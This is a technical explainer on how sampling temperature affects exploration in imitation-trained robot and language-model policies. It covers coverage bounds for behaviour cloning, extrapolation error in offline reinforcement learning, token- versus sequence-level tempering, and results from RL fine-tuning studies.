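Theorem 1 concerns a mixture of the clone and this average. The average has a weight of 1/max(A, H, log(Hn)), and long episodes get some extra smoothing. The mixture keeps the clone's reward guarantee, up to a constant factor. For actions that the demonstrator plays less often than about 1/A, its coverage is about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithms. For more common actions, the coverage guarantee can be weaker by another factor of A. This coverage hardly shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, unlike the limit for uniform noise.

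In the game from Proposition 3, with 10,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, the formula gives the better action in the rare state a probability of about 0.49%, and the policy slips in about 0.5% of the common episodes. Uniform noise gave that action a tenth of the probability and caused ten times as many slips. The mixture does better because it adds noise mainly in states where the clone's choice was only a guess, and spreading a guess over several actions loses little.

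Theorem 2 shows that no method can do much better. The proof uses A actions, only one of which earns a reward. The demonstrator nearly always plays the rewarded action, but with probability 1/(2n) it plays one particular other action. There is about a 61% chance that this other action never appears in n demonstrations, and then it can't be identified from the data. A policy that must cover it has to spread a small allowed probability of mistakes over all the candidates. Any method that matches the clone's guarantee on reward therefore has coverage of at most about log n / A. Theorem 1 comes close to this limit when episodes have no more steps than there are actions.

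These results may not transfer directly to real policies. The guarantees assume that states repeat often enough to be counted, but a robot almost never receives the same camera image twice. Wagenmaker and colleagues approximate the average for robots by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree. The lower bounds come from games designed to be difficult, so they show that cloning and uniform noise can fail, but not how often.

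Wagenmaker and colleagues discuss concurrent work on language models by Chen and colleagues that is more favourable to ordinary training. Chen and colleagues found that a closely related form of coverage generalises faster than the training loss, and that this coverage predicts how well a model does when it can sample several answers and keep the best. Wagenmaker and colleagues respond that cloning can still fail to provide coverage, especially when there are few demonstrations.

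### Why offline reinforcement learning stays inside the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, without trying anything new. Researchers usually want to keep the policy inside the support of the data.

Many of these methods train a network Q(s, a) to predict the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For a recorded step that earned reward r and led to state s′, the network's training target is:

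r + d × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here d is a discount slightly below one. The maximum runs over all actions, including those that never appear in the data for state s′. For such actions, Q is extrapolated, with no recorded reward to check it against. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

An estimate can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum tends to select one that is too high. If 256 actions were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would exceed the true value by about 2.8 standard deviations on average. The training target then passes this overestimate back to the previous state, and repeated updates spread it to earlier states.

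Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of them collected that data by acting in the simulator. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps from an expert. It extrapolated high values for actions the expert did not take, so it soon preferred those actions and failed to learn the task.

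A larger dataset may not solve this. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. The estimated values became very large while the actual returns were negative, and adding samples did not close the gap.

The usual remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the data support. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), in which a model of the data generates candidate actions, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. For discrete actions, the relative threshold described earlier determines which actions are candidates. A threshold of zero gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of one gives pure imitation.

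Fujimoto and colleagues compared the discrete version of BCQ with other methods on Atari games, using ten million steps of play from one partially trained player. Many of the existing methods scored below that player. BCQ did at least as well as the player did when it made no random exploratory moves, but the improvement was often so small that they likened BCQ to robust imitation.

### Matching a density and staying within a support

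A policy can stay close to its data in two ways. A density constraint penalises the policy for departing from the frequencies of actions in the data. A support constraint bars actions outside the data and lets the policy choose freely among the rest. Kumar and colleagues give the example of data collected by a policy that acts almost at random. A new policy that matches the frequencies in those data must also act almost at random, even if the data cover every action well enough to identify the best one.

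Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in two formulas. Let p_D(a | s) be the frequency of an action in the data. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight τ, the best policy is:

π(a | s) ∝ p_D(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

Their in-sample softmax does not weight actions by their frequency in the data. It gives each action in the support of the data a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / τ), and gives all other actions zero probability. They call τ a temperature, but it is not the sampling temperature T.

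Suppose τ is 1, and the data contain a poor action (value 0) 95% of the time and a good one (value 1) 5% of the time. The penalised policy takes the good action 12.5% of the time, while the in-sample softmax takes it 73% of the time. A smaller τ brings both closer to always choosing the good action, but the penalised policy needs a larger reduction to offset the good action's rarity in the data.

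Sampling at a temperature T above one lies between these two formulas. The penalised policy raises the data's probabilities to the power one, the in-sample softmax raises them to the power zero within the support, and the sampler raises the network's probabilities to the power 1/T. A higher T therefore makes the policy depend less on the frequencies, as a support constraint does. However, the sampler has no value estimates to favour good actions, and the network's support includes every allowed token. As T grows without bound, the sampler approaches a uniform choice among all these tokens, most of which a support constraint would bar.

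Choosing the threshold for a support constraint involves a trade-off. Kumar and colleagues prove a two-term bound on lost reward. The first term grows as the policy becomes free to reach states that are rare in the data, where value estimates are poor. The second measures how much reward the constraint rules out. Lowering the threshold increases the first term and reduces the second.

The paper illustrates this with a grid where the goal is at the bottom left but most of the data leads to the bottom right. Unconstrained learning spreads errors from rarely visited squares to the others, while following the policy that produced the data misses the goal. An intermediate constraint keeps the errors from spreading and loses little reward.

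The experimental case for support constraints is weaker than the theoretical one. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR, approximates a support constraint by limiting a statistical distance between samples from the learned policy and the data. They report that it outperforms BCQ when the data come from a poor policy. Wu, Tucker and Nachum re-implemented BEAR in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and tested it on four simulated robots, with five datasets for each. At the recommended setting, the policy almost never satisfied the distance limit, so BEAR in effect applied a strong penalty for departing from the data. A fixed penalty did slightly but consistently better.

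Xiao and colleagues found that Kullback–Leibler penalties worked poorly on data from weak policies, and that their own method matched or beat the alternatives. They also point out that BCQ depends on a learned model of the data, and that this model can generate actions the data never contained. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), accumulating errors limit how far a policy can improve on the one that collected its data, so the constraints have to be strong.

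These reasons to distrust predicted values for unseen actions don't rule out trying them. Fujimoto and colleagues note that when a learner can act, an overestimate may help, because it leads the learner to try the action and the outcome then corrects the estimate. Rollouts at a temperature above one can provide the same kind of correction. GRPO, for instance, uses the reward each rollout earned and needs no value estimate for untried actions. Getting that information requires a real attempt, which for a robot may mean a collision.

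## How token-level temperature acts on whole action sequences

A robot command takes seven tokens, and a written answer can take thousands. The sampler applies the temperature to each token separately and rescales the probabilities at every step. The power formula for whole sequences rescales them only once, so a sequence with probability p generally doesn't end up with a probability proportional to p^(1/T) when sampled token by token.

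### Tempering each token and tempering the sequence

Suppose a policy writes two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5. Only one token can follow A, while four equally likely tokens can follow B. The policy can therefore produce one sequence starting with A, with probability 0.5, and four starting with B, with probability 0.125 each.

At T = 2, the power formula takes the square root of each sequence's probability. The sequence starting with A gets 0.707, and those starting with B get 0.354 each, or 1.414 together. After rescaling, the policy starts with A one third of the time and with B two thirds of the time.

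Token-level sampling gives a different result. A and B are equally likely, as are the four tokens that can follow B, and equal probabilities stay equal at every temperature. The sampler therefore still picks A half the time. No temperature changes the probability of any of the five sequences, even though the one starting with A is four times as likely as each of the others.

To write the difference as a formula, let h be the tokens so far, a a candidate for the next token, and c a complete continuation after a. By the chain rule, the full sequence has probability p(h) × p(a | h) × p(c | h, a). Sequence-level tempering raises this product to the power 1/T, and summing over all continuations gives the weight of a. The factor for h is the same for every candidate and cancels, which leaves:

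q(a | h) = p(a | h)^(1/T) × ζ(a) / Σ_b p(b | h)^(1/T) × ζ(b)

ζ(a) = Σ_c p(c | h, a)^(1/T)

Token-level sampling uses the first line with every ζ set to one. In the example, ζ is 1 for A and 4 × (1/4)^(1/2) = 2 for B, which gives the odds of 2 to 1.

Karan and Du proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025) that tempering whole sequences differs from tempering each token. Sequence-level tempering raises the probability of each possible future after a token to a power and then adds up the results, while token-level tempering adds up the probabilities first and then takes the power. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, isolated ζ, the factor missing from token-level tempering. Both papers use temperatures below one, which sharpen the distribution, to make a language model favour its most likely answers. The formula also holds for temperatures above one, which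 flatten the distribution, because the algebra is the same.

However, the effect of ζ reverses at T = 1. If n equally likely continuations follow a token, its ζ is n^(1 − 1/T), which grows with n when T is above one and shrinks with n when T is below one. Sequence-level flattening therefore favours tokens with many likely continuations, and sequence-level sharpening favours tokens with one likely continuation.

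*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two equally likely first tokens. The first leads to two sequences with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the second to two with probabilities of 0.25 each. At T = 0.5, sequence-level tempering picks the first token 57.6% of the time. At T = 2, the same formula gives 48.7%, so the preference reverses. Token-level sampling picks the first token 50% of the time at both temperatures, and would do so even if it could use a different temperature at each step.

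Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, turn this into a general rule for sharpening. The ratio between the two methods' odds for a pair of tokens depends only on how spread out the continuations of each token are, as measured by Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes ordinary entropy. Extending the rule to flattening gives a ratio of exp((1 − 1/T) × (H_B − H_A)), where H_A and H_B are the Rényi entropies of order 1/T of the continuations of tokens A and B. In our example H_A is zero and H_B is log 4, so the ratio at T = 2 is again 2.

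Ji and colleagues point out that the methods agree on the last token of a sequence, because nothing follows it. The methods also agree wherever ζ is the same for every candidate. In other cases they can differ as much as any two distributions can, even for two-token sequences, according to a later paper by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*.

### Higher temperature, less varied sequences

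Raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single choice, but it can lower the entropy of the whole sequence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) challenges the common claim that a higher temperature makes a language model's output more diverse.

Raising the token-level temperature can lower the entropy of the whole sequence. In an invented example, the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and 1,000 equally likely tokens can follow A but only one can follow B. At T = 1, the entropy of the whole sequence is 6.54 nats. At T = 2, the sampler picks B 25% of the time, so it picks A less often. The choice after A was already uniform and can't become more random, so the total entropy falls to 5.74 nats.

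The reverse is probably more common in a policy trained on demonstrations, where the likely first token leads to familiar, predictable continuations. The example still shows that measuring entropy at each token cannot replace counting the different things the policy does.

### Would tempering whole sequences be better?

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) correctly points out that token-level tempering ignores what comes later, and calls it "myopic". Sequence-level tempering does look ahead, but this could harm exploration, because a policy spreads its probability widely when it has not learned which action to take as well as when it has many good options.

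In the earlier example, the policy has 256 bins with a flat tail of 253 useless ones. A useless first bin might make all bins equally likely for each of the remaining six tokens of the command, while any other first bin leaves those tokens with the example's distribution. At T = 1.6, ζ would then be about 16 for the favourite and about 260,000 for each useless bin. Under sequence-level tempering, each useless bin would be about 29 times as likely as the favourite to come first, so nearly every command would start with a useless bin. Under token-level sampling, 26% of commands would still start with one.

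Sequence-level tempering also takes a lot of computation. Computing ζ exactly for the first of seven tokens requires a sum over 256⁶ continuations, about 280 trillion. Ji and colleagues estimate it by drawing a few continuations from the original model and averaging p(c)^(1/T − 1). The exponent is positive for sharpening (T < 1), so no continuation contributes more than one, but it is negative for flattening (T > 1), so the rarest continuations contribute the most. At T = 2, a continuation with a probability of one in a million contributes 1,000 but appears on average once in a million draws. An estimate from a few draws will therefore usually be too low.

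Experiments with the sequence-level approach have sharpened the distribution or cut off unlikely tokens, with mixed results. Karan and Du approximated sequence-level sharpening by repeatedly redrawing parts of an answer and accepting or rejecting each change. On 500 competition mathematics problems, one seven-billion-parameter model solved 74.8% this way, compared with 69.0% with token-level sharpening and 49.6% with ordinary sampling. The method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

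By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that their sequence-level sampler performed poorly when people rated short passages of text. They suggest that token-by-token methods may capture structure that the sequence-level version misses. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens. One version rescales the remaining probabilities at each token, and the other rescales them over whole sequences. The sequence-level versions did worse in most configurations. None of these results shows whether token-level or sequence-level sampling explores better at a temperature above one.

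### How tail draws add up

With token-level sampling, the policy can draw from the tail at every token. If the useless bins have a total probability of u at each token, the chance of drawing at least one of them in seven tokens is 1 − (1 − u)⁷. The third column of the table lists this chance for the 256-bin example.

The last column assumes that the task requires the rare useful bin for one particular number in the command and fails if any of the other six numbers gets a useless bin.

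| Temperature | Useless bins, one token | At least one useless bin in seven tokens | Useful bin drawn and no useless bin in the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1 in 1,060 |
| 1.2 | 4.5% | 27.5% | 1 in 460 |
| 1.6 | 26% | 88% | 1 in 750 |
| 2.2 | 64% | 99.9% | 1 in 42,000 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.6 makes the useful bin 8.4 times as likely but a useful command only 1.4 times as likely, because at least one of the other six tokens is now usually a useless bin. The best temperature is about 2.2 for the single token and about 1.3 for the whole command. At 1.3, a useful command appears about once in 400 draws.

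Longer sequences make this worse. A rollout of 50 commands has 350 tokens, and the chance of drawing at least one useless bin is already 96% at T = 1. If a single such draw made the rollout fail, a policy would need a tail share below 0.2% per token to complete half its rollouts. A policy that completes half its rollouts with a larger tail share must be able to recover from many of its tail draws.

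These figures depend on strong assumptions. The calculation treats the seven tokens as independent draws from the same distribution, although the distributions for a gripper command and a sideways displacement are usually quite different. It also counts every tail bin as an error, even one next to the most likely bin that would hardly change the movement.

Independence between tokens is the least realistic assumption, because an autoregressive policy can fit its later tokens to an unusual early one. This can produce the kind of command that exploration is meant to find, one that is unusual but coherent.

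An odd first token can leave the policy continuing from a beginning that was not in its training data. Its next distribution may then be flatter, which makes further odd tokens more likely. A policy can also stay confident and continue consistently from a mistake. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that an early mistake in multi-step reasoning can lead to a coherent but wrong solution.

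Correction and amplification determine how much damage the first tail draw does, but they don't change the chance that one occurs. That chance depends only on how the policy behaves before it has made a tail draw. If the tail share up to that point is 26%, the chance is still 88%, whatever happens afterwards.

### From one odd action to an unfamiliar state

A robot acts in a closed loop, where each command changes what the cameras show and the next command depends on the new images. If the hand moves somewhere the operator never took it, the policy has to predict an action for a scene that isn't in its training data. That prediction is less reliable, so the next command may take the hand further from familiar scenes, a process researchers call compounding error.

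The loop can also help the policy complete rare actions. Suppose the operator reached for a can from the right in 5% of recordings. If one rare draw starts the hand moving to the right, the next image resembles those recordings, and the policy will probably finish the reach without another rare draw. If the recordings don't contain the sampled action, though, they may not show how to continue from it.

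Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classical bound on compounding error in 2010. A simple version assumes that a task has H steps, that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Let ε be the clone's average probability of choosing a different action, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits. The clone's total expected reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most:

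ε × H²

The proof is based on the clone's first mistake. Until then, the clone has taken the same actions as the demonstrator, so it faces states the demonstrator would also have faced. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is therefore no greater than the error rate at that step. After that mistake, the clone can lose no more than the reward of the remaining steps, which is at most H. The error rates over all H steps sum to εH, and multiplying by H gives the bound.

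If the error rate is the same at every step, the exact sum over the remaining steps is εH(H + 1)/2, about half as much. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the possible loss. With an error rate of 0.1%, a 100-step task can lose up to about 5 of 100 units of reward, and a 200-step task up to about 20 of 200.

The guarantee for clones in the previous section contains the same factor of H². It describes the worst case, in which one mistake loses all the remaining reward. If the policy always returns to familiar states within k steps and then carries on as before, the loss is closer to k × ε × H, which grows only linearly with the length of the task. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and recovery within five steps, the loss is about half a unit instead of five.

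Temperature affects the bound through ε, which has to describe the policy as it is sampled. A clone with a low error rate when it always picks its most likely token can have a much higher one at T = 1.6. The bound also counts every departure from the demonstrator as a mistake, even one that solves the task in a better way. It therefore limits how much reward exploration can lose relative to imitation, but it doesn't predict whether a rollout will discover something useful.

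The choice of tokens also affects how errors grow. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses the rounding error from replacing continuous commands with tokens. Some learned tokenisers have small errors on the expert's data but can cause much larger ones when the policy runs, because a small change in the state can abruptly change the chosen action. Equal-width bins can keep the error during deployment close to the error on the expert's data.

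This guarantee covers rounding, which changes a command by at most part of a bin. Sampling a token from the tail of the distribution can move the command across its whole range, so the smoothness of the bins offers little protection at high temperatures.

### Different tokens, same action

In text-based agents, which act by writing commands, sampling from the tail often fails to produce new behaviour. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, argue that temperature adds variety at the wrong level. A sentence sampled at a high temperature may use different words but parse to the same action, or it may not be a valid action at all. Yet changing a single word, as from "open the wooden door" to "open the wooden box", can send an agent down a different path.

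Neighbouring robot action bins, like synonyms in text, can be different tokens with nearly the same effect. If a policy centres a bell curve with a standard deviation of four bins on one sideways displacement, the token has an entropy of about 2.8 nats, equivalent to a uniform choice among 17 options, but nearly all of those options are practically the same movement. An even choice between passing an obstacle on the left or the right has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, yet it leads to two different behaviours. An operator who tunes the temperature to reach a target entropy could therefore get more jitter without any new routes.

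Something similar applies to long written answers. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu observe that a chain of reasoning contains a few important choices, such as which proof technique to use, followed by many tokens that work out their consequences. Raising the temperature for every token also adds randomness to the routine ones.

Gurjar and colleagues designed their method, DORA, to choose among complete actions. At each step, the language model first decides whether to explore. If it does, it lists 20 candidate actions in one response, and DORA removes those the agent has already tried in the same situation.

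DORA then scores the remaining candidates by the log probabilities of their tokens. A candidate scores well if these are high on average and vary little, since one very unlikely token often means a malformed command. DORA draws an action from a softmax over λ times these scores. λ acts as an inverse temperature, so lowering it makes the choice among candidates more even. Either the model picks λ or a fixed schedule sets it.

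The first test of DORA was a game with five buttons, where the best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The agent, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, had 500 presses and received a summary of past results before each one. The test measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always pressing the best button.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 worked well here, cutting average regret from 86.9 to 34.6. At T = 1, the agent never pressed the best button in the second half of the game in 85% of runs. At T = 1.5, this happened in no runs. DORA did somewhat better, with a regret of 28.7, and two classical algorithms designed for such games scored 25.7 and 17.6. This result fits the argument about levels, because the buttons differ only in the name of a colour, so choosing a different colour word always means choosing a different action.

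The results were quite different in TextWorld, a set of cooking games in which the agent has to write each command itself. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 39.4 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 27.7 | 17.7 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 44.6 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 60.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 73.6 |

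Always choosing the most likely token scored higher than sampling at every higher temperature for all three models, and Gurjar and colleagues attribute the decline to invalid or incoherent commands. The steep drop already at T = 1 suggests that these models put a lot of probability on text the game can't use. The scores measure how well the agent played while sampling at each temperature, not whether a few of the noisy attempts contained something that later training could have reinforced.

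Variety among complete actions was not enough by itself either. Another experiment with the Qwen model kept the list of candidates but picked from it uniformly at random. The TextWorld score was 15.3, compared with 29.2 for asking the model for its next action and 45.4 for full DORA. Choosing uniformly among valid-looking actions was harmful, much as a very high temperature is for a single token, because the agent needed the model's probabilities to tell promising candidates from poor ones.

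DORA also helped agents escape repetition. With the smaller Llama model, an agent that simply asked for the next action repeated an earlier action in the same situation 612 times across the TextWorld games, and reached a new state within three steps in only three of those cases. With DORA, the agent repeated itself 185 times and escaped 36 times. Part of this improvement comes from DORA's rule that removes actions the agent has already tried, which the temperature baselines didn't have. Applying the same rule to high-temperature sampling would show how much of DORA's advantage comes from choosing between whole actions.

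## What higher temperatures have gained in practice

The agents in TextWorld did badly at high temperatures because they had to act on every token they sampled. In training, a policy can instead explore at a high temperature, learn from the attempts that succeed, and afterwards always pick its most likely token. Failed attempts take up computing time but aren't counted in the final score.

### A robot policy trained at T = 1.6

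The clearest robotics example is SimpleVLA-RL, a training method that Li and colleagues released in September 2025. They started from OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA. The official OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers, so it has no action logits to divide by a temperature. They therefore went back to the language model's token output, with 256 action tokens. The policy first learned to imitate demonstrations. They then trained it in simulation with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

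The rollouts were sampled at a temperature of 1.6 instead of 1.0. In evaluation, the policy always picked its most likely token, so an initially rare action affected the scores only if training had made it the top choice.

The table compares success rates before and after reinforcement learning. LIBERO and RoboTwin are simulated benchmarks, and RoboTwin's robots have two arms. LIBERO-Long is a set of ten long tasks. The real robots ran policies trained only in simulation.

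| Test | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average of four task sets | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO-Long, all demonstrations | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| LIBERO-Long, one demonstration per task | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| RoboTwin 1.0, four tasks | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, twelve tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Real robots, four tasks | 17.5% | 38.5% |

These gains come from the whole method, so Li and colleagues isolated the effect of temperature by training on LIBERO-Long at 1.6 and at 1.0. They plotted both learning curves for about 300 training steps and marked the advantage of 1.6 as 15%. If they mean percentage points, the comparison probably started from the policy with one demonstration per task, because a policy that starts at 86.5% can gain only 13.5 points.

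The comparison covers two temperatures on one set of tasks. It supports 1.6 over 1.0 for this policy, but it doesn't show whether 1.3 or 2.0 would have done better.

They also made two other changes to encourage exploration. The first, dynamic sampling, discards every group in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. They report a 15% gain from this too.

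The second change lets one update raise a token's probability further. GRPO normally stops rewarding an increase once the probability has grown by 20%, and raising this limit to 28% gave a gain of 10%. The limit matters most for rare tokens. If every update reached it, a token would need about 34 updates to climb from 0.1% to 50% under the old limit and about 25 under the new one.

The three gains can't be added together, because the effects of the changes partly overlap. For example, a higher temperature produces more mixed groups, so dynamic sampling has fewer groups to discard.

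### Fifty-six tokens at once

Unlike the policies in the previous section, OpenVLA-OFT predicts a chunk of several motor commands at a time and decodes the chunk's tokens in parallel. A chunk has eight commands in LIBERO and 25 in RoboTwin. With seven numbers per command, a LIBERO chunk contains 56 tokens. The sampler draws each token without conditioning on the others, so the policy isn't autoregressive within a chunk. It can respond to an unusual draw only when the next image arrives, which in LIBERO is eight commands later.

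The earlier calculation of how tail draws add up assumed that tokens are independent. That assumption is unrealistic for an autoregressive policy but suits this one. In the 256-bin example with a flat tail, each token had a 26% chance of landing in a useless bin at T = 1.6. A chunk of 56 tokens would then contain about 15 useless ones on average, and a robot following it would hardly ever finish a task.

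Since the policy learned from rollouts at 1.6, its distributions must look quite different. They may resemble bell curves. If so, a temperature of 1.6 widens the spread by only about a quarter, and most unusual draws land near the intended movement. This is an inference from the outcome, and it may not hold for a policy that spreads more probability across unlikely actions.

### Pushing instead of grasping

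In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration shows it grasping the can, carrying it over and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can straight to the target instead. It also learned to push in a task that required placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behavior "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

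Pushing could succeed because the reward depended only on whether the object ended up in the right place. Rewarding each stage of the demonstrated routine, such as closing the gripper around the can, would have penalised pushing.

Li and colleagues don't attribute the pushing to the higher temperature alone, though it is the kind of rare action that extra randomness might uncover. They also trained the policy with dynamic sampling, the looser limit on updates and no penalty for drifting from its starting point. A run at T = 1.0 with everything else unchanged could show whether the policy learns to push without the extra randomness.

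Pushing may not have been new to the model. In the abstract published with the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Li and colleagues describe the patterns as going beyond those in the previous training, but the paper's evidence concerns the demonstrations for these particular tasks. OpenVLA's earlier training on other robot tasks may have included pushing. A clumsy grasp can also turn into a push if the gripper closes late and knocks the can forwards, so the policy might have needed only a few slightly unusual commands to find the new strategy, each close to something in its data.

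### No demonstrations, no learning

SimpleVLA-RL failed completely when the policy had seen no demonstrations of the task. On five RoboTwin tasks, Li and colleagues compared versions of the model given 0, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per task before reinforcement learning.

| Demonstrations per task | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

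Without demonstrations, no rollout succeeded, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. Each of these tasks takes more than a hundred steps, and even at T = 1.6, a policy that hasn't learned the task would need to sample a long series of correct actions by chance.

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum level of initial ability. In a task where the robot picks up two bottles, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a policy trained on 100 demonstrations from 1.2% to only 4.3%, while a policy trained on 1,000 went from 29.7% to 68.3%. At a success rate of 1.2%, only about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain a success.

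The starting rate doesn't fully explain the size of the gains, though. With 100 demonstrations, the can-moving policy started at 9.4% and gained 42 points, while a policy for placing a phone on a stand started at 10.1% and gained fewer than nine. A shortcut like pushing may have been available in only one of the tasks, but the results aren't enough to confirm this.

### Two comparisons in language models

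Two NVIDIA studies from 2025 compared sampling temperatures for training language models. Both used GRPO on problems where a program can check the answer, and both tested the finished models at a temperature of 0.6.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. They compared temperatures of 1.2 and 0.6 near the start of training and again near the end.

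Early on, the low temperature made training unstable, and the reward and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell. At 1.2, rewards started lower because noisier answers are more often wrong, but then rose steadily and overtook the others. Near the end, when the model was already strong, 1.2 again gave better progress and steadier validation results. *Scaling Up RL* shows these results as curves, without final scores for the two settings, and warns that they may depend on the model.

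The comparison also leaves out T = 1.0, so the benefit of going from 0.6 to 1.2 could have come mostly from no longer sharpening the distribution, rather than from flattening it.

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics at three temperatures, including 1.0, which they found too high. The table gives the model's accuracy on two years of AIME and on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

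| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.0% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 43.8% |
| 0.6 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 50.1% | 45.6% |
| 0.85 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% | 47.1% |
| 1.0 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 51.6% | 45.7% |

A temperature of 0.85 scored highest on all four tests, but it beat 1.0 by only 0.1 to 2.3 points. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at about 0.7 points from randomness in the test answers alone. Scores could vary more between training runs. The evidence against 0.6 is stronger because it scored lowest on every test.

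They explain the result by the model's entropy, averaged over the tokens it writes and measured after dividing the logits by the temperature, T. At a temperature of 0.6, entropy began at about 0.15 and stayed below 0.2, so the model explored little. At 0.85, entropy rose from about 0.26 to 0.38. At 1.0, it began at about 0.4 but fell to 0.22. They suspect that the early rewards at 1.0, which were three to four per cent worse than at 0.85, pushed the model back towards safe choices. Based on these and other trials, they recommend choosing the temperature that keeps this entropy near 0.3.

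The highest starting temperature therefore didn't produce the most exploration by the end of training. *Scaling Up RL* similarly reports that a high temperature raised the initial entropy but only delayed its collapse, the point at which the model settles on a narrow set of answers. So the recipe also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model and periodic resets of that reference.

Extra entropy didn't always help in that study either. One setting made updates penalise poor answers less strongly. Entropy stayed higher, partly because the model took longer to stop producing those answers, but the results were worse.

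### Sampling several plans and choosing one

A high temperature can also help outside training if something filters the samples before the robot acts. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Trials and Errors* with language models that plan a robot's actions in words. At each step, the planner samples several candidate actions at a high temperature. A second copy of the model scores each candidate from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

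The full method also learns while it runs. After the robot acts, a third copy evaluates the result and later re-evaluates earlier decisions. The method uses these evaluations to update both the planner and the scorer.

The table shows the results without candidate selection, without learning, and without either. The first task is fitting objects into a simulated cupboard, scored by the share of objects placed in any compartment. The second is a set of long household tasks.

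| Version | Cupboard | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither selection nor learning | 44.5% | 10.4% |
| Selection only | 45.2% | 12.5% |
| Learning only | 53.5% | 11.5% |
| Both | 60.2% | 33.7% |

Choosing among varied candidates hardly helped when the scorer had not learned from outcomes. Hong and colleagues found that such a scorer gave confident but inaccurate scores. In another test, removing only the scorer's training cut success on household tasks from 33.7% to 12.2%. The full method also took about three times as long per step as the version with neither candidate selection nor scorer training.

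These comparisons change sampling and selection together, so they don't isolate the effect of temperature. They do show that a wide range of candidates helps little if the selector can't identify the good ones.

An invented example shows how the selector affects the best temperature. In it, the most probable bin of the 256-bin policy solves 80% of tasks, and only the rare useful bin solves the other 20%. The policy either acts on one draw or samples 20 candidates and passes them to a selector. A perfect selector always picks a correct candidate if there is one. With a flawed selector, each wrong candidate has an independent 5% chance of outscoring every correct one.

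| Temperature | One draw | 20 candidates, perfect selector | 20 candidates, flawed selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 72% | 80% | 73% |
| 1.6 | 47% | 83% | 54% |
| 2 | 27% | 84% | 42% |
| 3 | 8% | 74% | 30% |

With one draw, any randomness lowers the success rate. With a perfect selector, the best temperature is about 2, because the selector needs only one good candidate out of 20 and never picks a wrong one. At higher temperatures, 20 draws often miss the favourite bin, so the success rate falls. With the flawed selector, the best temperature is zero again, because each wrong candidate is one more that it might pick by mistake.

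Like the perfect selector, GRPO compares rollouts after their outcomes are known. This helps explain why training can benefit from a temperature that would ruin a policy that acted on every sample.

### Why the best temperature differs

The robot policy did well at a temperature of 1.6, the small language model at 1.2 and the larger one at 0.85. These temperatures may differ partly because some policies were more confident than others when reinforcement learning began.

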